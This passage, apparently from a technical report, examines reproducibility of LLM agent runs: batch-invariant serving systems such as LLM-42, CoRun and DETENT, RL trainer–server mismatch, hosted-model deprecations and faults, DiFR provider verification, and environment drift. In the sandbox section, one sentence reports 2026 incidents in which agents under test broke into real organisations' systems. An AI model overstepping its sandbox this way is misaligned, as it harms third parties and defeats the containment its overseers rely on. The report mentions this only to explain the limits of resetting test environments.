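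SGLang's mode also covers sampling. Instead of drawing one random number per token, the sampler adds noise to every score and takes the highest total:

$$y = \arg\max_i \left(\frac{z_i}{T} + g_i\right), \qquad g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i),$$

where each $u_i$ is a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. With noise of this form, known as Gumbel noise, token $i$ wins with exactly its softmax probability. Gond and colleagues explain that SGLang computes the noise from the seed with a hash function, so the same input and seed always produce the same sample.

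Xin and colleagues found an exception to this guarantee. Seeded outputs stayed the same when every request in the batch sampled with a temperature, but they changed in all 20 tests in which one neighbouring request used greedy decoding or top-p sampling. An operator who relies on SGLang's seeds would have to keep greedy and top-p requests on a separate server.

Deterministic modes also slow down every request on the server, including those that don't need deterministic answers. Gond and colleagues had ten requests running on SGLang when an eleventh arrived. In the standard mode, the server produced 931 tokens a second. If the eleventh request needed a deterministic answer, all eleven had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415. Across eight workloads in which all requests were available from the start, the deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24% to 36%. When requests arrived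 at 12 a second, it raised the median reply time from 2.15 seconds to 4.64.

### LLM-42: check the fast answer afterwards

LLM-42, built by Gond and colleagues, avoids this by keeping the fast kernels unchanged and checking their output. It relies on most tokens coming out the same whatever the batch. The server generates a few dozen tokens in the usual way, then runs them through the model again under fixed conditions.

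With a window of four tokens, the server first processes the prompt without mixing in other users' requests, so the first token, $T_0$, is reliable. The fast path then proposes $T_1'$, $T_2'$ and $T_3'$. The verifier feeds $T_0$ and the three proposals through the model together, always with the same number of tokens, and computes what should follow each one: $T_1$, $T_2$, $T_3$ and $T_4$. If the first three match the proposals, the server keeps all four. If the first mismatch is at $T_2$, it keeps $T_1$ and $T_2$, discards the rest and continues from there. Every check yields at least one new token, so the process can't stall.

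Even when the fast path produces the same tokens as the verifier, it may have stored slightly different keys and values, which could change a later token when two candidates have nearly equal scores. The server therefore overwrites its cache with the verifier's values after each check, and users see only tokens that have passed.

Checking is fast because the tokens are already known, so the GPU can process them in parallel. Larger windows further reduce the time per token but waste more work after a mismatch. LLM-42 recomputed 6.8% of tokens with 32-token windows and 46% with 256-token windows. It addressed this tradeoff by checking 32-token windows from eight requests at once.

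LLM-42 lets customers choose determinism for individual requests. In the test with eleven requests, it produced 911 tokens a second when one request was deterministic, close to the standard 931. This would suit a company that wants exact repeats for audits and regression tests but not for ordinary traffic.

### CoRun and BlockLock: keep the shape constant

Most standard kernels are position-invariant, so a request's result can change only with the size of the batch. Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, therefore keeps the size constant. It processes each prompt alone. While the model generates replies, CoRun pads every batch to 256 places with dummy tokens, so the batch has the same shape whether a request shares it with 5 others or 255. Two operations do depend on position, so CoRun stops splitting attention during reply generation and uses a fixed tree to combine results from several GPUs.

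Each request also has its own random-number state, so its sequence of random draws doesn't change if the server moves the request to another place in the batch when a different request finishes.

Zhao and colleagues prove that these measures give identical text, using the same kind of induction that applies to two copies of a model. Their small experiment ran 32 prompts on each of three models, first alone and then together, and generated at most 8 tokens per prompt. All the outputs matched, but most of the splits described so far happened after token 8. The claim therefore depends mainly on the proof, which assumes that every kernel behaves as expected at a fixed shape. The H100 attention routine would break that assumption.

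CoRun delivered 15% to 324% more throughput than vLLM's deterministic mode. On one set of requests modelled on real traffic, vLLM's standard mode finished generating text in 37 seconds and its deterministic mode in 124. CoRun spent the first 30 seconds processing only prompts, one at a time, but then generated text at up to 83% of the standard mode's peak rate. Because padding is wasteful when few requests are active, CoRun was slower than vLLM's deterministic mode when it padded a batch with one active request to more than 64 places. CoRun is meant for large jobs in which hundreds of requests run together, such as evaluating an agent on a whole benchmark.

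*BlockLock* processes prompts together rather than one by one. In its main version, each prompt occupies a row of fixed width, padded to a multiple of 64 tokens, in a batch with a fixed number of rows. The other rows can hold anything. This version ran 2.15 to 2.22 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic mode and only 0.5% to 0.8% slower than ordinary batching in PyTorch, though PyTorch's batching is a much weaker baseline than a tuned production server. Qi and colleagues also built an imitation of CoRun, which took more than three times as long as ordinary batching. They note that the comparison doesn't isolate the slowdown from handling prompts one by one.

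### TBIK: one tree for any number of GPUs

All these methods assume that the number of GPUs stays the same. Under tensor parallelism, some layers give each GPU its own columns of the weight matrix, and the outputs are simply placed side by side. Other layers divide the sums themselves. With $C$ GPUs,

$$XW = \sum_{i=1}^{C} X_i W_i,$$

where GPU $i$ computes the partial product $X_i W_i$ and an all-reduce adds the parts. Changing $C$ regroups the sum, even if every kernel is batch-invariant. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* reports that changing only the number of GPUs moved Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the AIME'24 problems by more than 4%.

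The remedy, Tree-Based Invariant Kernels or TBIK, makes every set-up add in the pattern of one binary tree. Suppose a sum has eight parts, $t_1$ to $t_8$. A standard kernel on one GPU adds them from left to right. Two GPUs add four each and then combine the totals, which is a different order. TBIK always computes

$$\big((t_1+t_2)+(t_3+t_4)\big)+\big((t_5+t_6)+(t_7+t_8)\big).$$

One GPU can compute the whole sum, two can each compute one of the large brackets, or four can each compute one pair. Each setup adds the same numbers in the same order, and only the GPU that does each addition changes.

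TBIK complements batch-invariant kernels, which normalisation and attention still need. The TBIK experiments combine the two and vary both the batch size and the number of GPUs, from one to eight. A transcript from an eight-GPU server might therefore be reproducible on a smaller server of the same kind.

### DETENT: fix the choice of kernel

Xin and colleagues argue that SGLang and vLLM give up more speed than necessary. Many of the fast kernels a server chooses from are individually batch-invariant. With these kernels, the batch can change a request's output bits only by changing which kernel the server chooses, so fixing that choice is enough to prevent the change.

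The difficulty is knowing which values to hold constant. By the DETENT team's count, FlashAttention-3 alone has 18,472 configurations, and measuring each one once would take nearly five days on four GPUs. In DETENT, a programmer writes the server's selection rules as a short program. A solver traces how information about the batch flows through that program and finds the smallest set of values, called pins, that would keep the batch from affecting the choice of kernel if held constant. Llama-3.1-70B needs six pins, three for attention and three for the all-reduce, and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B needs nine.

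The pins can take many values, some much faster than others. A tuner tries values on a sample of the expected traffic and keeps the best. Tuning took between 10 and 19 minutes per workload, and the values then stay fixed while the server runs. One pin sets the size of the pieces into which attention divides the cache, so DETENT can still split long contexts, unlike the engines' own modes and CoRun's decoding phase.

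On the two models, each spread over four H100s, DETENT took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as the standard server, averaged across loads for each workload type. The deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. Some of the widest gaps come from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. In two cases where every system ran at a load it could sustain, the SGLang and vLLM modes still took at least twice as long as DETENT.

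Settings tuned for the wrong kind of traffic slow inference, though the output would still be reproducible. When the team served long documents with settings tuned for chat, Qwen took up to 4.17 times as long per token as with settings tuned for long documents, and the median wait for the first token rose from 0.24 seconds to 4.75.

The test most relevant to agents used sampling. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Llama-3.1-70B each produced 512 seeded answers at temperature 1. The team then regenerated them with different neighbours in the batch and different parts of the prompt in the cache. All 512 answers from each model matched bit for bit. Throughput was 84% to 92% of the standard server's. This is good evidence that randomness in sampling needn't prevent an exact rerun, although the answers were solutions to school mathematics problems, not agent runs with tools.

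### Rival measurements

Each of these systems looks best in its own developers' tests. The DETENT figures come from Xin and colleagues' own tests, which didn't include CoRun. LLM-42 is the only one of these systems that two rival teams have tested, and they got quite different results.

| Measured by | Comparison | Share of requests that must be deterministic | Result for LLM-42 |
|---|---|---|---|
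| Gond and colleagues | SGLang's deterministic mode, eight offline workloads | 100% | Faster on seven, 6% slower on one |
| Zhao and colleagues | CoRun and vLLM's deterministic mode | 100% | Slower than both |
| Xin and colleagues | DETENT, chat requests arriving over time | 2% | Median reply takes 1.15 to 1.20 times as long |
| Xin and colleagues | DETENT, chat requests arriving over time | 100% | Median reply takes 3.9 to 5.1 times as long |
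| Xin and colleagues | DETENT, long documents, offline | 20% or less | Throughput 0.4% to 2.6% higher |

The first two rows conflict less than they seem, because the baselines differ. SGLang's deterministic mode has also become faster. Xin and colleagues found that it ran 1.76 times as fast on their version of SGLang as on the older version that LLM-42 uses, while LLM-42 ran at about the same speed on both. LLM-42 may well have lost its advantage over that mode when every request must be deterministic.

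LLM-42 also seems to work less well with some models than with others. Zhao and colleagues found that it discarded 18% of the tokens from its fast path with Qwen3-8B, 24% with Qwen3-32B and 45% with Qwen3-30B-A3B. They suggest that the rate is highest for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, because rounding can change which experts process a token.

But they also concede that LLM-42 does well when few requests need determinism or when the load changes unpredictably. Unpredictable load is a problem for CoRun because it has to fix its batch size in advance. The choice depends mostly on the traffic. A benchmark run in which every request has to be reproducible would favour CoRun or DETENT. LLM-42 is more practical for occasional audits on a busy public service, because ordinary customers' requests still use the standard kernels.

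### What the guarantee covers

Xin and colleagues write a request's output as

$$y = F(x, s;\, M, D, T;\, B).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $s$ the seed, $M$ the model, $D$ the deployment (the serving software and its version, the type and number of GPUs, and how they share the work), $T$ the tuned settings and $B$ everything about the batch. Batch invariance keeps $y$ the same when $B$ changes, but not when $M$, $D$ or $T$ changes.

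The guarantee thus holds only for one model on one deployment with one fixed configuration. On GSM8K, DETENT's light-load settings split attention and its heavy-load settings didn't, so retuning the same server for a different load could change its text. CoRun's guarantee likewise excludes changes to the hardware, kernel version, number format or GPU count. TBIK relaxes the limit on GPU count, but none of the methods covers a move to a different type of GPU.

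A developer who wants to rerun an agent next year would need to archive the transcript, the model weights, the exact server build, and the settings, and would need access to the same kind of GPU. This is possible, but it requires keeping much more than a prompt and a seed.

The guarantee also does not cover a change in $x$, such as a different character in a tool's reply. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists the existing methods and finds that they all target text models. It finds no equivalent yet evaluated for text-to-image models, which is a further problem for agents that also generate images.

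### Why reinforcement learning drives this work

Few people would buy this much engineering in order to replay an agent. Much of the demand comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers, called rollouts, and a trainer adjusts its weights to make the well-rewarded ones more likely. One step of a basic version is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \mu\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{rollout}}}\big[R(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{learner}}(a,\theta)\big].$$

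The model samples an answer $a$ and receives a reward $R(a)$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction to move the weights $\theta$ to make $a$ more probable, and $\mu$ sets the step size. The method is called on-policy because the distributions $\pi_{\text{rollout}}$ and $\pi_{\text{learner}}$ are supposed to be the same.

In reinforcement learning, companies generate rollouts with fast serving software and compute gradients with separate training software, often on a different number of GPUs. Both programs hold the same weights but round differently, so the training answers come from a slightly different model than the one being trained. On Llama-3.1-8B, Xin and colleagues found that a standard trainer matched the server's log-probabilities bit for bit on 1% to 48% of tokens, depending on the training step.

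The mismatch can ruin a training run. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model without correcting for it, the reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly with importance weighting, which rescales each contribution by the ratio of the two probabilities. It also went smoothly when the lab made the server and the trainer agree to the last bit. Exact agreement is therefore not the only fix, but it leaves no discrepancy to estimate and correct.

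Xin and colleagues tested a training recipe that was already known to collapse in BF16. With the standard software, the average reward fell from 0.73 at step 299 to 0.44 at step 500, and the model's score on AIME'24 dropped from 29.2% to 8.5%. With DETENT on both sides, the reward reached 0.84 and training was still stable at step 600, though each token took 1.18 times as long. They compared one run of each kind, on a recipe chosen for its instability, so the result shows that the mismatch can make training collapse, but not how often it does.

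This origin has shaped the methods. A training run needs every rollout to be exact, so its engineers care more about total throughput than about serving an occasional deterministic request. They need the server and the trainer to agree now, and have little reason to care whether either will give the same output next year. Agent developers still benefit, because a server that matches a trainer bit for bit under any load will also match its own earlier output. Xin and colleagues name reinforcement learning for agents as their next target, because agents build up long contexts, where splitting attention helps most.

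### The case against determinism

Some researchers think the effort to make inference reproducible is misdirected. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that a language model represents a distribution over possible answers, $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, and that forcing it to give one answer per prompt hides most of what there is to know about it.

They offer four kinds of evidence. Tests that use a single deterministic answer underestimate both what models can do and how easily rewording a prompt disrupts their performance. Abilities that emerge as models grow show up when researchers sample many answers, but can be missed when they look only at the greedy one. Methods that sample several lines of reasoning and take a vote perform worse when every line is the same. A deterministic test may never produce rare but dangerous answers, which makes a model look safer than it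 is.

These are good reasons not to judge a model by one greedy answer, but they don't count against reproducible inference, because sampling can be reproducible too. Joshi and colleagues define bitwise determinism in a way that rules out sampling, and under that definition their conclusion follows. But CoRun, DETENT and SGLang's deterministic mode all support sampling with a seed. A researcher can run a prompt with a thousand seeds, get varied answers, and later reproduce any of them.

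Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every thousand samples. Greedy decoding may never reveal it. Testing with 3,000 different seeds has about a 95% chance of finding at least one case, since $1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 0.95$. If the server is also reproducible, engineers can replay that case while they look for the cause. Joshi and colleagues themselves call bitwise determinism extremely valuable for debugging, regression testing and some scientific audits.

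Part of their case still holds despite the reply. They worry that determinism lets an attacker repeat a successful exploit reliably, and a seeded system gives the same ability to anyone who can choose the seed. A service could reduce that risk by choosing the seeds itself and keeping them secret. They would also prefer that engineers aim for a stable distribution of answers, or answers whose meaning stays stable, rather than bitwise identical outputs. That seems right for someone who only wants a trustworthy average score, and it takes far fewer resources, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know why an agent deleted a particular file in a particular run.

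### What hosted services promise

Most developers rent their models, so they can't install any of this. According to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs and promises only "mostly consistent" results for a fixed seed. It also returns a system fingerprint, a code that helps customers notice changes on the server. OpenAI therefore doesn't guarantee bitwise reproducibility, and it is unclear whether any other major provider does.

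Providers seem to know how to make inference reproducible. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek uses deterministic execution for its V4 model to help with debugging and to make the later stages of training reproducible. But a company that uses deterministic execution internally isn't committed to offering it to customers, who share servers with a changing set of other users and would have to pay for the slower kernels. For now, the dependable way to get a bitwise repeat is to run an open-weight model on hardware that the developer controls.

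## Models, websites and tools that change between runs

Batch-invariant kernels reproduce a reply exactly only if the model, the software and the input all stay the same, and an agent's developer rarely controls all three. If the developer rents the model, the company that hosts it can reconfigure or withdraw it. Other people edit the web pages, databases and software packages that the agent uses, which causes environment drift. Environment drift is change between runs in anything outside the model that the agent reads or acts on.

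### Settings and versions of hosted models

Setting the temperature to 0 was long the obvious way to make a hosted model less variable, but Anthropic has now withdrawn the option. According to *Model deprecations* in Anthropic's developer documentation, version 2026-10-21 of its API returns an error if a request sets the temperature, top-p or top-k. Earlier versions return the same error for non-default values on Claude 4.7 and later models. Anthropic advises developers to leave the settings out and guide the model through the prompt instead. Developers can request consistent wording in the prompt, but this doesn't turn off sampling.

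Other providers offer some control. OpenAI promises only "mostly consistent" results for a fixed seed. Khatchadourian requested a temperature of 0 from Google's Gemini models, but Rabanser and colleagues found that users can't set the temperature of reasoning models. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore treats the model call as the one input that a replay tool can record but not reproduce. It reports one exception, a local model that replayed exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed.

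A developer can request a particular version of a model. Many of Anthropic's model names contain a date, such as claude-sonnet-4-20250514. Anthropic describes a model as active, legacy, deprecated or retired. A legacy model no longer receives updates, which implies that an active one can. A deprecated model still works but has a retirement date, and requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Three recent models were retired 12 to 14 months after the dates in their names.

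| Model | Date in its name | Retirement announced | Retirement date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 May 2025 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 |

Khatchadourian and Yagubyan both tested Claude Sonnet 4, so nobody can now repeat those experiments through Anthropic's own API. Amazon and Google set separate schedules for the versions of Claude they operate, so some users may keep access for longer. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again, but the weights alone would not be enough for an exact rerun.

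Switching to the recommended replacement doesn't make exact replay possible, because it is a different model and may split the same text into different tokens. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Haiku 5.5's tokenizer produces more tokens for the same text than Claude Haiku 4.5's.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

Developers can tell that something has changed when a request fails, but other changes cause no such failure. The release notes have entries on 24 of the 49 days from 22 September to 9 November 2026. Most concern new features or billing, but a few would affect a rerun of an existing agent.

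On 3 November, Anthropic announced that text from the existing models Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that lets software recognise machine-written text. It also said that text from Sonnet 4.6 might lack the watermark if the request changes the temperature, top-p or top-k. This suggests that the watermark affects how the decoder picks tokens. If so, adding the watermark could change which token the decoder picks from the same scores and random draw, even though the model's name and weights stay the same.

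Stored reasoning can also disappear from a transcript. An agent's program sends a reasoning model's earlier working, or "thinking", back with later requests so that the model can build on it. Thinking from Claude Sonnet 5.5 works only in the account that produced it or an account linked to it. If a colleague at another company continues the run from an unlinked account, the API drops the thinking before the model sees it. The request still succeeds, so the colleague may not notice that part of the context is missing.

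Whether a request succeeds can depend on when the account was created. For accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 by default returns an error if a program edits an earlier message and then sends back thinking from a later turn.

Since 2 November, developers have also been able to store a conversation on Anthropic's servers and send only the new messages. The stored conversation expires five minutes after its last request, so developers who want to return to it after that need their own copy.

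### Three faults behind one model name

Two customers can also get different behaviour from the same model on the same day. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how this happened with Claude in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It aims for the same quality on all of them, which is a much looser standard than producing the same tokens.

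The first fault was in routing. On 5 August, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for an upcoming version with a million-token context window. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of the model's requests went to them.

Routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to go to the server that had handled the first one. If the system had routed every call independently, an agent making 31 model calls would have had a 22% chance of at least one misrouted call at the initial rate. With sticky routing, fewer runs would go wrong, but an affected run could get most of its replies from the wrong servers. A rerun might start on the right servers, and a developer could not find the cause of the difference in the agent's request.

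The second fault was a configuration error on the TPU servers. From 25 August, the servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some people who asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. It did not affect customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms.

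The third fault came from a rounding problem. The models calculate token probabilities in BF16, but the compiler (which translates the model's code into TPU instructions) converted some operations to FP32 to save time. Two operations could then give different results for which token was the most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped from the candidates. Engineers had noticed this in December 2024, when the servers occasionally dropped the top token at temperature 0. Greedy decoding is supposed to pick that token, so they added a workaround.

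In late August 2025, Anthropic fixed the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a different bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic confirmed that this bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 3.

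This bug was very hard to replay. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The behaviour also depended on which operations ran before and after the faulty one, and on whether debugging tools were on. The engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but they rolled back the change there as a precaution.

Anthropic then switched to an exact method for finding the top tokens, and notes that this may slightly change which tokens pass the top-p threshold. The repaired service therefore may not exactly match the one customers had before the faults.

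The company's evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. As in the GSM8K experiment, a benchmark score can stay nearly the same when a server's output changes.

Anthropic also says that it never reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. This is consistent with batching, which can change the tokens in a reply without making answers worse on average.

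### How DiFR checks a provider's outputs

A customer who suspects a fault can't confirm it by resending the request, because a server that is working correctly may also return different text. This matters especially for agents. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests by Moonshot AI, the maker of the open-weight model Kimi K2, in which some companies hosting the model reached only 61% to 72% similarity to a reference version on rough measures of tool use.

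Their method, DiFR (Divergence-From-Reference), measures how far each of the provider's tokens is from the token that a trusted copy of the model would have chosen, so it doesn't require two texts to match. In the main version, the provider generates a text with a known seed. The verifier then runs the prompt and the finished text through its own copy in one pass, which gives the scores at every position. Many servers, including SGLang in its deterministic mode, sample by adding Gumbel noise to the scores, and the seed lets the verifier calculate the same noise.

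Suppose the provider chose token $t^*$ and the verifier's calculation favours token $\hat t$. With scores $z_i$, noise $g_i$ and temperature $T$, the divergence is

$$\delta = (z_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (z_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}).$$

It is zero if both picked the same token, small if the two tokens were nearly tied, and large if the provider's token was far behind.

For the earlier customer-support agent at temperature 1, the totals after adding noise might be 2.70 for looking up the order, 2.65 for escalating, 1.40 for asking for clarification and −0.50 for denying the request. If the provider's text is an escalation, the divergence is 0.05, which rounding could easily explain. If it is a denial, the divergence is 3.20, which points to a different model, a wrong setting or a bug.

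The verifier reads the provider's text instead of generating its own, so a mismatch at one token doesn't affect the comparison at the next. In an ordinary rerun, the two texts would diverge after a mismatch.

When Karvonen and colleagues compared honest set-ups, more than 98% of tokens matched, but the figure was often over 95% even with minor misconfigurations. A single short reply is therefore weak evidence of whether a set-up is misconfigured. The verifier has to average the divergence over many tokens and compare it with the average for set-ups it already trusts. The table shows how well this worked for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of three models. Each figure is the probability that a batch of tokens from the faulty set-up gets a higher score than a batch from an honest one, so 0.5 is chance.

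| Fault | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| KV cache compressed to 8 bits | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The small temperature error was hard to detect because the outputs of honest servers with different GPUs already differed. When the verifier used the same GPUs and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even this error.

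Averages can also hide rare errors. In one test, the sampler ignored the scores 1% of the time and picked at random between the two leading tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the plain average didn't reveal this error, but counting only the most extreme divergences revealed it with 10,000 tokens.

Whether a server counts as running a model honestly is partly a choice. One widely used program for running models diverged from the reference about as much as a server with a compressed KV cache did. Karvonen and colleagues left the program out of their main baseline and say that users must decide for themselves whether to accept a difference of that size.

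In November 2025, they audited five companies that served Llama-3.1-8B to the public, using 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 output tokens for each. They used temperature 0, which removes the need for a shared seed. Groq's outputs were close to the BF16 reference. SiliconFlow's resembled those of an 8-bit version of the model, which is what the company advertised. The other three diverged more. Two of them wrapped each prompt in an older template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the gap, so their divergence doesn't necessarily mean that their computation was worse.

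The DiFR verifier needs the model's weights, so the provider of a closed model can use it but customers can't. An audit at temperature 0 also can't rule out that a dishonest company serves the proper model at that setting and a cheaper one at all others.

### Web pages and search results

Even an agent with perfectly reproducible inference reads data that can change between runs. Hydari and Iqbal note that a seed can't keep a web page or a database row the same or prevent a timeout.

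A website can change its prices, move a button, block automated visitors or disappear. A search engine can return the same pages in another order, and an agent that opens only the first result then reads a different source. Resetting the agent's browser restores its cookies and open tabs, but not the state of the site's servers.

An agent's observation may differ between runs even if the page is unchanged. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference for its main API, shows that a fetched page can come with its retrieval time and a search result with the page's age. If the agent's context includes these details, the context changes from one day to the next. The API also returns the text of search results encrypted, so a developer comparing two runs can see the titles and addresses but may not be able to see how the text differed.

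A tool's rules can also change. On 7 October 2026, Anthropic restricted the web-fetching tool in Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents, to addresses that have already appeared in certain parts of the session. An address in a user's message or a search result qualifies, but one that appears only in the output of a command does not. The restriction reduces the risk that an agent leaks data. However, if an agent ran a script in September and opened a link from its output, a rerun would now get an error at that step, even if the page had not changed.

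Benchmarks that use the live web go out of date for the same reasons. *WebVoyager* (2024) includes tasks such as finding a hotel for particular dates, which no agent can complete as written once the dates have passed. Researchers can move the dates forward, but later agents then take a slightly different test from earlier ones.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) adapts questions from BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of finding obscure facts on the open web, but has every agent search a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. A researcher can repeat a search a year later and get the same results, provided the search software is also the same. The test is less realistic, since the agent never meets a dead link, a blocked page or a site that has changed its layout. This seems a good trade for comparing two agents, but the results are weaker evidence of how either would perform on the web itself.

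### APIs and databases

Agents also call other companies' software directly through APIs, to get a weather forecast or look up an order. An API's owner can rename a field, require a new kind of login or shut the service down. The agent may then send the same request in both runs and get data in one and an error in the other.

ToolBench, a benchmark from 2023, used more than 16,000 real APIs from an online marketplace. As APIs expired or changed, some tasks became impossible, and an agent's score came to depend on when it was tested. *StableToolBench* (2024) addressed this with a virtual server that combines stored responses with a language model, which imitates the APIs and can answer new calls. But the model may give an answer that the real service never would, and its answers can vary between runs unless the server stores them for reuse.

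Temporary failures can also change a run. Anthropic lists "unavailable" and "too many requests" among the errors its web and code tools can return. An agent that reads such an error may retry, choose another tool or give up, and each choice leads to a different run. The failure may have ended before anyone tries to reproduce the run.

Changes in data can also be useful in an experiment. Khatchadourian points out that restarting an agent under equivalent conditions tests whether its behaviour repeats, while changing a value tests how it responds to new evidence. If a customer's balance has fallen since yesterday, an agent that now refuses a loan may be behaving consistently. An experimenter should decide beforehand which decisions ought to stay the same and which may change.

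Resetting the test environment restores a database that runs inside it, but not one that belongs to another company. Some companies offer a separate test version of their API, though customers may have little control over when that version changes either.

### Packages and container images

A coding agent usually depends on software packages that other people publish. If the instructions for building its environment list a package without specifying a version, each rebuild may install a newer version.

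On 21 October 2026, Anthropic released version 2.0.0 of its Python package for calling Claude. By default, the package uses the new version of the API, which rejects temperature settings. An agent program that sets the temperature to 0 on an older model and always installs the newest package could therefore work on 20 October and fail on 22 October, even though nobody had edited the program or changed the model.

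Developers can prevent this by recording the exact version of every package. They can also store a container image, a file that bundles a program with its libraries and settings. A saved image is much safer than saved instructions for building one, because a rebuild downloads the packages again, and some may no longer exist. Developers can refer to the image by its digest, a code computed from its contents that identifies only that image, because a label such as "latest" can point to new contents every week.

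Software benchmarks had the same problem. Users of SWE-bench, the collection of real software problems from which SWE-Bench-Verified comes, originally had to build the old projects and their dependencies themselves. A changed dependency could break a build and make a correct patch look wrong. In 2024, the maintainers moved the evaluation into containers. Changed dependencies are the kind of drift that a reset handles best, because the files are inside the environment and a stored image restores them all.

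### Clocks and timeouts

Resetting an agent's environment restores its files but not the system date. If a developer restores an environment after six months, the files and notes may be from May while the system date is in November. Logins may have expired, and a note that reads "the deadline is next week" is now wrong. The restored run therefore takes place under a combination of conditions that did not exist in the original run.

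The simulated clock in *ContractBench* shows that a test environment can control the time its own tools report. The environment can't change the date on outside servers, and a false date may even prevent it from connecting to them, because websites prove their identity with certificates that are valid only between certain dates.

Timeouts are harder to control because a reset does not restore the machine's earlier load. Anthropic's code-running tool returns an error when a program exceeds its time limit, so the same program may give the agent a result in one run and an error in another.

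### Other users and agents

Many environments contain other people. A colleague may close the support ticket an agent is working on, or a stranger may buy the last seat on a flight. In a shared account, someone else's requests may use up the quota and cause an error for the agent. Resetting the agent's files doesn't undo what these people did, and a developer can't ask them to do it again at the same moments.

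Customers who talk to an agent are also part of its environment. A person asked the same question twice will probably answer it differently the second time. The airline test in τ-bench replaces the customer with a language model, which an experimenter can reset completely. But the simulated customer's words can vary for the same reasons as the agent's, so an exact rerun requires both models to be reproducible.

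If a developer resets only one agent in a system with several, the others still remember the first attempt. One of them may refer to a file that the reset removed, or refuse a task because it has already done it. The developer has to restore all the agents to the same moment, along with any messages in transit between them.

### What the agent's own earlier run leaves behind

The first run can change the starting point of the second. The coding agent working on the leap-year bug may leave a new test file in the folder. If nobody removes the file, the agent will find it in the next run and may conclude that someone has already started on the problem. A support agent that issued a refund in its first run will find the refund in the customer's record in its second, and may rightly decline to issue another. The two decisions differ because the record changed, which doesn't show that the agent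 is inconsistent.

Khatchadourian therefore recommends resetting the simulated state between attempts whenever the tools can change it. This works well for files and databases inside the environment, but developers may forget to clear less visible traces, such as notes in the agent's long-term memory or a program still running in the background.

An earlier run can affect a later one even if the developer has restored every file, because some traces of it remain with the provider, out of the developer's reach. The earlier run may have used up part of a daily allowance. It may also have left its prompt in the server's cache, which, as explained earlier, can change how the server rounds its sums.

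### Effects outside the sandbox

Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from everything else. A reset can restore the sandbox, but it can't undo an email or payment that has already left it. The sender can apologise or ask for the money back, but neither erases the original email or payment.

A reset can make such effects worse. If an agent pays an invoice and the developer then restores the environment to its state before the payment, the agent's records will show the invoice as unpaid, and a rerun may pay it again. Some payment services let a program attach an identifier to each request and ignore a second request with the same identifier. This prevents a double payment only if the rerun reuses the original identifier, and it doesn't reverse the first payment.

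Research on replay mostly avoids the issue. *Causal Agent Replay*, for example, excludes real tools with side effects and uses reproducible imitations. That is sensible for finding which step caused a failure, since measuring how often an agent issues a refund could otherwise mean issuing many real ones. But success with imitation tools is not evidence that an agent's actions in the outside world can be undone.

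An environment called a sandbox may still be open to outside systems. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026 and a disclosure by Anthropic in July 2026 both concern agents that broke into the systems of real organisations during tests. Resetting the test environment could not undo what the agents did to those systems.

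## Restoring snapshots and replaying recordings

Resetting a test environment doesn't reset systems outside it, but developers can prevent much of the other drift in a rerun. They can save the environment's state and restore it, so that the agent starts with the same files and running programs as before. They can also record what the environment sent to the agent and replay it.

### What a saved state contains

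A container runs programs with their own files and settings but shares the host machine's operating-system kernel. The image it starts from holds only files, so every program in a new container starts afresh, and anything that existed only in memory, such as an unsaved edit or the variables in an open Python session, is lost. If a developer saves a running container as a new image, the image also leaves out any folder the container shares with the host, which often contains the agent's project.

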